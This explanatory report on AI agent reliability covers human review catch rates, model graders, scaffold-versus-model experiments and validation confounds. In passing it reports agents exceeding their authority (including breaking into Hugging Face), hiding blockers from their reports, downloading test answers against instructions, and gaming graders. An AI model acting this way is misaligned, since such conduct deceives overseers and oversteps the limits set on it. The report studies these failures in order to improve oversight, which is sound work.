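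Capability and consistency mostly improved together in this test. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was no more likely than GPT-6 Astra to solve a question at least once in four tries, but the chance of solving it all four times rose from 94.9% to 97.5%. Training on average success could produce this pattern, although the scores can't show what caused it.

More reasoning had a similar effect. Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's effort setting from lowest to highest increased the share of questions it solved on all four tries from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its chance of at least one success stayed at 97.9%. The benefit depended on the type of question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more effort raised the 16-answer score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Across all the models, misreading an image caused about 73% of wrong answers.

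These scores probably understate how dependable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them repeatedly or on the variants.

The exam also consists of single questions, with no tools or actions, so its scores aren't failure rates for agents. Agents work over many steps, and their errors can compound or be corrected.

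## How do human review and automated checks lower the failure rate?

Human review and automated checks reduce the failures users see by catching some of an agent's errors before they affect anyone. In experiments, people have often caught fewer than half of the errors.

### From a wrong decision to a wrong refund

Suppose an airline's rules forbid refunds to economy passengers without insurance, but its AI agent decides to give one. A program can check the decision against the booking record and block the refund before it goes through. If the program misses the error, a clerk can still reject the refund. If the clerk misses it too, the airline pays, and the agent's error becomes a failure in use.

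The airline can still limit the damage afterwards by checking a sample of completed refunds, following up complaints and reversing the mistakes it finds. It can also add each mistake to the agent's tests, so that the next version has to handle the same request correctly before release.

Tests before release can't replace later checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents work, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance and thorough tests of multi-step work cost too much for most companies.

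### The arithmetic of review

If reviewers correct every error they catch and never spoil a correct output, then:

delivered failure rate = agent's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Agent's error rate | Review | Delivered failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% |
| 20% | One reviewer who catches 80% of errors | 4% |
| 20% | Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% | 0.8% |
| 20% | Two reviewers who each catch 80% but have the same blind spots | 4% |
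| 5% | One reviewer who catches 80% | 1% |
| 5% | One less watchful reviewer who catches 40% | 3% |

In the last row, the agent makes a quarter as many errors as before, but the delivered failure rate is only slightly below the original 4%. So if reviewers pay less attention to an agent that rarely makes mistakes, the delivered failure rate could stay nearly flat while models improve.

This result comes from a model, not from measurements, and it holds only if the reviewer previously caught at least 75% of the errors. If the reviewer had caught fewer, the delivered error rate would have started above 5%, and it would fall to 5% even if the reviewer stopped checking altogether.

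### How companies supervise their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how companies build and check agents already in use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. They found the first interviewees through their own professional contacts, and publicised the survey at events about agents, in an online course and on social media.

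Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows with a fixed structure. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share that used human evaluation at all. It doesn't support the claim in the study's abstract, repeated in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation. Even for a random sample of this size, the figure's margin of error would be about 15 percentage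 points. The figure also covers checks during development, not just checks of live outputs, so it isn't the share of companies that review everything their agents do.

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some teams sent experts the outputs the judge had low confidence in, along with a random sample of the rest. Other teams limited what an agent could damage, for instance by letting it read a system's records but not change them.

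Pan and colleagues conclude that companies achieve reliability through this kind of design rather than through better models. Their evidence shows that companies often supervise deployed agents closely, but it doesn't establish that supervision made those agents succeed, because the study did not compare them with agents that companies abandoned. The data also predate VentureBeat's 2026 surveys, in which most companies that deploy agents allowed some changes without review or planned to.

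### Approving and interrupting agents

Data from Claude Code suggest that people approve most individual actions almost automatically. The agent originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them.

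A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Experienced users check fewer actions in advance but intervene more often. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, as The Decoder reports, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also cautions that some users may have been changing a default setting they never wanted, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

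### How many errors do people find?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in known places. In the study, 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

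Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have missed most of the bad code.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant.

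A better display may not help people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

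The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that they had rejected with the old display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the rows of green check marks, some of them incorrect, contributed to the higher confidence.

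Human reviewers had their lowest catch rate in the largest experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose.

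People also miss errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript.

Reviewers may also follow an agent's lead when there is no error to find. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts faced choices with more than one reasonable answer. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The trial measured deference rather than missed errors, but the result means a person's approval isn't always an independent judgement.

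### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have blocked about 16 of these commands if their misses had been independent of the automated check's.

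Several different AI reviewers together can catch more errors than one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study didn't count false alarms, so the combined list might also have contained many of them.

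People can also contribute knowledge that an AI reviewer lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure in the material, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection. However, the person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors in the three experiments, although other agents may have caught some errors first.

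### Do reviewers relax when an agent does well?

Some evidence suggests that success makes reviewers less watchful. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their later experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

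These studies cover a single session or a few tasks. None followed the same reviewers as they moved from a weaker model to a stronger one, which would be the direct test.

Reviewers in the experiments also caught too few errors for growing complacency to offset much of an agent's improvement. If an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as Anthropic's testers' did, the failure rate after review still falls from 16.6% to about 4.8%.

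Complacency could cancel out an improvement of that size only if reviewers had been catching at least 75% of errors, and none of these experiments found an overall rate that high. Specialists who check familiar work and are accountable for the results might catch that many. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how well such specialists do.

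### How accurate are language models as graders?

A language model can check every output, which people rarely have time to do, and its judgments often match those of human reviewers. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a model and a human agreed in 97 of 100 runs on whether the agent had succeeded. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with the model in 43 of 50.

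Because two graders can agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. iPrefBench's 97% corresponds to a kappa of 0.94. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports values of 0.84 to 0.92 for a model that had notes on what each task required. However, the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises these values.

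A simple agreement rate can be very misleading when the agent being graded is good. If 95% of an agent's outputs are correct, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time, but it catches no errors and has a kappa of 0.

Like wrong answer keys, grading errors make improvement harder to see. Suppose a model grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and wrongly approves 10% of incorrect ones. If the agent's true failure rate falls from 20% to 5%, the measured rate falls only from 26% to 14%. At the 5% failure rate, about two thirds of the outputs the grader rejects are correct. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which compares model graders with experts on 931 runs, says that misjudging even 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank.

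Human experts also make mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information the model grader had. This makes the comparison fair, but the experts and the model can make the same mistake if that information is incomplete.

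Graders can be much better at finding errors when they see an agent's records as well as its reports. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI system for scientific research, altered some of the claims in the system's reports and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find them. The model was graded by F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flagged claims that had been altered. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.965 with access to the system's records and 0.268 with only the reports.

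Questioning an AI auditor also helped human reviewers find errors in a small test. In an hour with a paper and its code, four people found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while four others who could also ask the auditor about the records found 3.5.

### What can a check of the final state catch?

A program that inspects the final state of a database, as in τ-bench and ThinkingBox, can catch missing or unwanted changes. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time. But it can't check anything the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent gave a customer misleading advice.

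Checking only the final result also ignores how the agent reached it, so an agent could skip τ-bench's required confirmation and still pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes the same criticism of OSWorld and has people label each step of an agent's work instead.

A benchmark's designers work out the correct final state in advance. An airline can't do that for each new request, so its automated checks have to apply general rules. A real cancellation tool, unlike τ-bench's, could block the cancellation of an economy booking without insurance. That would prevent the wrong refund to the uninsured passenger even if the agent reasoned badly. It wouldn't catch the error if an insured customer had merely changed her plans and the agent recorded her reason as illness, because the record would satisfy the rule.

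Pan and colleagues found that coding agents are unusual in having fast automatic checks, since a program either runs and passes its tests or doesn't. An error by an agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

### The cost of review

Review takes time, so companies may want to check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 200 wrong. A clerk needs three minutes per review and catches 80% of errors. In the third row of the table, the 300 decisions in which the agent has least confidence are assumed to contain 150 of the errors.

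| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Wrong decisions delivered | Clerk time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | None |
| 300 at random | 60 | 48 | 152 | 15 hours |
| 300 with the lowest confidence | 150 | 120 | 80 | 15 hours |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 50 hours |

In the same 15 hours, the clerks catch two and a half times as many errors if the agent's confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, is therefore useful even when accuracy stays the same.

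Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from Scale AI, turn this into a method for deciding how much review an agent needs. If a company accepts a share c of outputs without review, then:

reliability = c × accuracy of accepted outputs + (1 − c) × accuracy after review

cost per case = cost of running the agent + (1 − c) × cost of a review

The method finds the confidence threshold that reaches a target reliability with the fewest human reviews, then tests that threshold on new cases. The researchers tried it with 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would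 therefore need about a third more reviews.

The method lets a company assume its reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it, so the result can be too optimistic. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases an agent sends for review may be harder than average, which would make reviewers less accurate on them. They recommend reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still meet its target.

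Review also becomes less efficient as agents improve. A clerk who catches 80% of errors from an agent with a 20% error rate finds one in about every 6 decisions reviewed, which takes about 19 minutes. If the agent's error rate is 5% and the clerk catches 40% of errors, finding one takes 50 reviews, or two and a half hours. A company might reasonably decide that review is no longer worth the time for small refunds, though not for decisions where one mistake is very expensive.

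### Returning errors to the tests

Catching an error during use can prevent others if it leads to a fix. In the DiscoveryAgent study, an AI auditor found that the research agent had downloaded the answers to its own test, despite instructions not to. The researchers restored the last state saved before the download, tightened the restrictions and continued from there.

Developers also need to know whether a fix works on cases they haven't seen. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gave Anthropic examples of harmful actions that Claude Code's automated check had missed. Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo retested it on examples it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld examples that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If Anthropic had retested only the examples it was given, it might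 not have noticed the new misses.

Checking for an intermittent error takes more than one test. An agent that still gets a certain request wrong one time in five has an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row, and it takes 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

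## Does reliability depend more on the model or on the system around it?

In experiments on coding tasks, changing the model usually affects an agent's success rate more than switching between well-built scaffolds. But an unsuitable scaffold can lower the same model's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, and developers have reduced some failures by changing only the system around the model. There is less evidence that weak validation keeps agents unreliable, because nobody seems to have compared failure rates between organisations that validate their agents well and those that don't.

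### The argument for validation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents have become much more capable.
2. They haven't become much more reliable.
3. Organisations with better validation have fewer failures.
4. Therefore, validation and evaluation infrastructure limit reliability more than models do.

Validation here means that a person checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Evaluation infrastructure includes test tasks, graders, logs and live monitoring.

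Many people defend some of the four steps, but few defend all of them. Pan and colleagues attribute reliability to system design rather than better models, and many practitioners seem to agree, since most of the people they interviewed used fixed workflows. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, calls the model one component among several. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower claim that researchers can't distinguish real capability from gaming of the tests without standard test software and analysis of agents' logs. That is a reason to evaluate agents carefully, but it doesn't imply that evaluation makes them fail less.

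Companies that sell testing, monitoring or labelled data have a commercial interest in how this question is answered. Applause, Fiddler AI and Scale AI, for example, have each published material on how often AI fails or how much human checking it needs. They could be right, but their interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Halving an agent's error rate reduces the failures that users see by the same amount as halving the share of errors that checks miss. To know which of the two rates is the main limit, a company would have to know which it could reduce more easily.

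### The argument for better models

The opposing view is that better models will remove most failures. Its most prominent advocates are model developers, who also have a vested interest. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and credited advances in training for this.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from a test it created after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI tested both models without the safeguards it uses in its products, so those safeguards can't explain the difference. Astra could still exceed its authority occasionally, because a test of 100 cases, for example, could show no failures even if the true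 rate were as high as about 3%.

OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2, were less encouraging. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that they were very smart but that the company had "more work ahead" to make them nice to work with, which it would prioritise in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this post and is harsher, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mowshowitz finds it most useful when the user can arrange the work so that it needs little judgement. That changes the system rather than the model, whereas Altman still expects better models to solve the problem.

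### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the largest efforts to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On some benchmarks, they ran the same models in two scaffolds.

Specialised scaffolds were more accurate than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

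In one comparison, the scaffold, or the system around the model, affected scores more than the model did. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports leaderboard scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. The change of scaffold lowered each model's score by 34 points, while the two models differed by 22 points in either scaffold.

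In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller effects when they compared three scaffolds that programmers already use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They tested seven models in each on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated runs with nothing changed to find out how much of the difference between scaffolds could be due to chance.

On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. These figures are medians over many pairs of runs. Most of the changes cancelled out, so no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points when averaged over the seven models.

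Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold was good at particular tasks. They looked at tasks where two scaffolds got different results in both the first run and the repeat. The same scaffold won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared two models the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four scaffolds on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The table also includes results from Agents' Last Exam, as Liu and Han report them.

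| Comparison | Difference between scaffolds | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 50 coding tasks | 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 22 points between those two models |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard coding tasks | At most 1.5 points on average, but up to 14 for one model | 57 points between the weakest and strongest models in Claude Code |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points across five scaffolds | 16.8 points across twelve models |
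| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 20 points across six scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | Up to 27 points, for GPT-4o | 7 points across three models in one scaffold |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 0.3% of the variance in results | 2.7% of the variance in results |

The variance shares in the last row look small because differences between tasks account for another 32%. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, reached when half of the attempts succeed, so the shares correspond to a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models.

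### Why the experiments disagree

The size of each effect depends on which scaffolds and models the researchers chose. Liu and Han's scaffolds are all mature coding products, so their results don't show what happens with a poor scaffold. Their models ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 5.5, which helps explain the 57-point gap. A company choosing between two leading models would probably see a much smaller difference.

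A scaffold can also score badly because testers haven't connected it to the benchmark properly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In such cases the system has a large effect on the score, but the problem is a basic engineering fault rather than the lack of an advanced feature.

Chance explains some of the largest differences in small tests. In the τ-bench comparison, the 27-point difference amounts to four of the 15 tasks, and repeating a single run could change a score by 13 points. That is too little data to conclude that scaffolds matter more than models in customer service.

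Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold, as the rival view predicts. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the second range covers fewer scaffolds and combines two models, so the comparison isn't clean. Liu and Han provide better evidence from a single strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every scaffold.

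Some scaffolds suit particular models. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web-browsing tests, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

OpenCode seems to have done poorly with Qwen because, unlike Claude Code, it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The improvement supports their explanation, but could be due to chance.

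Scaffolds often affected cost more than accuracy. For one model, Liu and Han's most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success rate. A cheaper scaffold could improve reliability indirectly if a company spent the savings on repeated attempts or human review.

Most of these experiments measure success rates, not other parts of reliability such as calibration. They also don't directly test the argument about validation. Replacing Claude Code with OpenCode changes the model's tools and instructions, but not whether a clerk approves a refund or anyone audits the results.

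### Ranking models is harder than ranking systems

Leaderboards can rank complete agents, meaning a model plus its scaffold, much more reliably than they rank models alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks, including the nine in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and estimated how well each ranking would hold up in a new test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84.

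For models, the formula is:

ranking reliability = M ÷ (M + I/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, t is the number of tasks, and s is the number of scaffolds. I is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and S is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds. R is the remaining variance.

Adding tasks shrinks I/t and R/(t × s) but not S/s. If M is 4, S is 2 and a leaderboard uses two scaffolds, its ranking reliability can't exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.80, even with unlimited tasks. Testing the same models in eight scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.94. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve the model rankings they studied by at most about 0.10.

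The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so these estimates are imprecise. Its scaffolds also differ more from one another than the three in Liu and Han's study, which may be why Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds strongly affect rankings. An airline should therefore test the complete agent it intends to use, because the best model in one scaffold may not be the best in another.

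### A fix for unreported obstacles

Instructions can reduce a failure that a new model has made more common. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this omission "blocker deception". For example, an agent might not mention that a missing file stopped it from finishing a task.

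According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the scaffold. But such instructions help only if the model can follow them, so the result depends on both the model and the scaffold.

This kind of fix doesn't necessarily help the agent complete more tasks. If a refund agent can't open a customer's insurance record and says so, the request is still unfinished, but a clerk knows to take over instead of assuming that the agent has dealt with it.

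### A safety lead for teams of agents

Putting one agent in charge of safety can also reduce failures without changing the model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

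Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test would push the average cost above $1,400. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

On average across five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than an ordinary team's. The researchers then tried several changes to the team:

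| Change to the team | Improvement in safety score over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be due to chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |

The safety lead could test the whole program and change any part of it. Review by other agents was much less effective. Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of assigning reviewers, each with ordinary and safety-focused instructions, and none reliably closed the gap with a single agent. This is evidence that adding checks is not enough, although human reviewers might have done better.

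Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain much of the gap, with each agent doing its own part and leaving the safety of the whole program to others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. Sonnet had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it could see the final results when it read the records, which could have influenced its judgements.

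More capable models didn't reliably solve the problem. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task (59 points) but the smallest gap (3 points) on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, because a program can catch every sepsis case by treating everyone, at great expense. The study also covers only Claude models. Still, it is a direct experiment on how a system assigns responsibility, and the safety lead's effect on the sepsis task was about as large as many differences between models in the coding experiments.

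### Do organisations with better validation have fewer failures?

There is no good evidence for the third premise of the argument for validation. Testing it would require comparing failure rates on similar work between organisations with strong and weak validation. Pan and colleagues' study doesn't make this comparison, and Sinch's survey counts withdrawn agents rather than failures.

Even if well-validated agents did fail less, validation might not be the reason. Organisations that test carefully may also have better engineers, newer models or simpler tasks. Suppose two companies use the same agent, which fails on 5% of simple refund requests and 40% of complex ones:

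| Company | Simple requests | Complex requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong validation | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Weak validation | 20% | 80% | 33% |

The company with strong validation has far fewer failures, but only because it gives its agent easier work. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the mix of requests, differs between the companies and affects the result. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. A bank might invest heavily in validation because its work is difficult and mistakes are expensive, and still have more failures than a company that uses agents to write product descriptions.

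A fair test would assign similar teams at random to stronger or weaker validation while keeping the model and tasks the same. Independent auditors would then check the same share of each team's results. Without those auditors, the teams with stronger validation might appear to do worse.

### How better measurement can raise the failure rate

A company's reported failure rate depends on how many failures it finds:

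reported failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures detected

| Company | True failure rate | Share detected | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Strong monitoring | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |

The company with stronger monitoring has fewer failures but reports more. If the other company doubled its detection rate to 80%, its reported failure rate would rise from 4% to 8% even though its agents hadn't changed. The Codex instructions could also raise the reported rate, because a developer can count a failure that an agent reports when it is stuck.

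The same problem appears in the sepsis experiment. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program and noticed harm less often than single agents did, but their programs missed far more sepsis cases. Counting only the problems that the agents noticed would have made the teams look safer.

By using a language model to search agents' logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found failures that their benchmarks' scores didn't show. Some agents had looked up the answers online, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A web-browsing benchmark typically gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details. Researchers can use the logs to tell harmless failures from expensive ones, but reading them doesn't make either kind less common.

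### Finding failures and preventing them

The infrastructure around an agent can reveal failures or prevent them. An airline that audits its refunds at the end of each month learns how many were wrong only after it has paid them. A cancellation tool that rejects requests from uninsured economy passengers prevents some wrong refunds, even if nobody records how often the agent tried to make them.

A test before release can do both, but only if someone acts on the result. If the airline runs the test and releases the agent anyway, customers get as many wrong refunds as they would have without it. Surveys that ask whether a company tests its agents therefore can't show how many failures the testing prevents.

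Agents can also use checks to correct their own work. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that verified their results, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that recovered from a tool error or missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some of the difference may exist because easier tasks are also easier to check. To measure the effect of verification itself, an experiment would have to require it on a random half of the attempts.

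The infrastructure can also cause failures. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents encountered an obstacle such as a crashing browser or missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but repairing the environment could help some agents without changing their models or adding review.

### When evaluation becomes part of training

Improving models and improving evaluation partly overlap, because developers also use graders to reward models during reinforcement learning. A more accurate grader can produce a more reliable model. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning.

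Suppose an airline tests its refund agent and finds that it ignores the insurance rule. The airline could block improper refunds in the cancellation tool, add a reminder to the agent's instructions, or ask the developer to train the model on similar cases. If the developer retrains the model, someone comparing results later would attribute the improvement to a better model, even though the airline's tests made it possible.

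Training a model with a weak grader can also teach it to exploit the grader. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that differs from what the user wants. A weak grader would have accepted most of the failures in Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests, so training a model with that grader would reward those failures.
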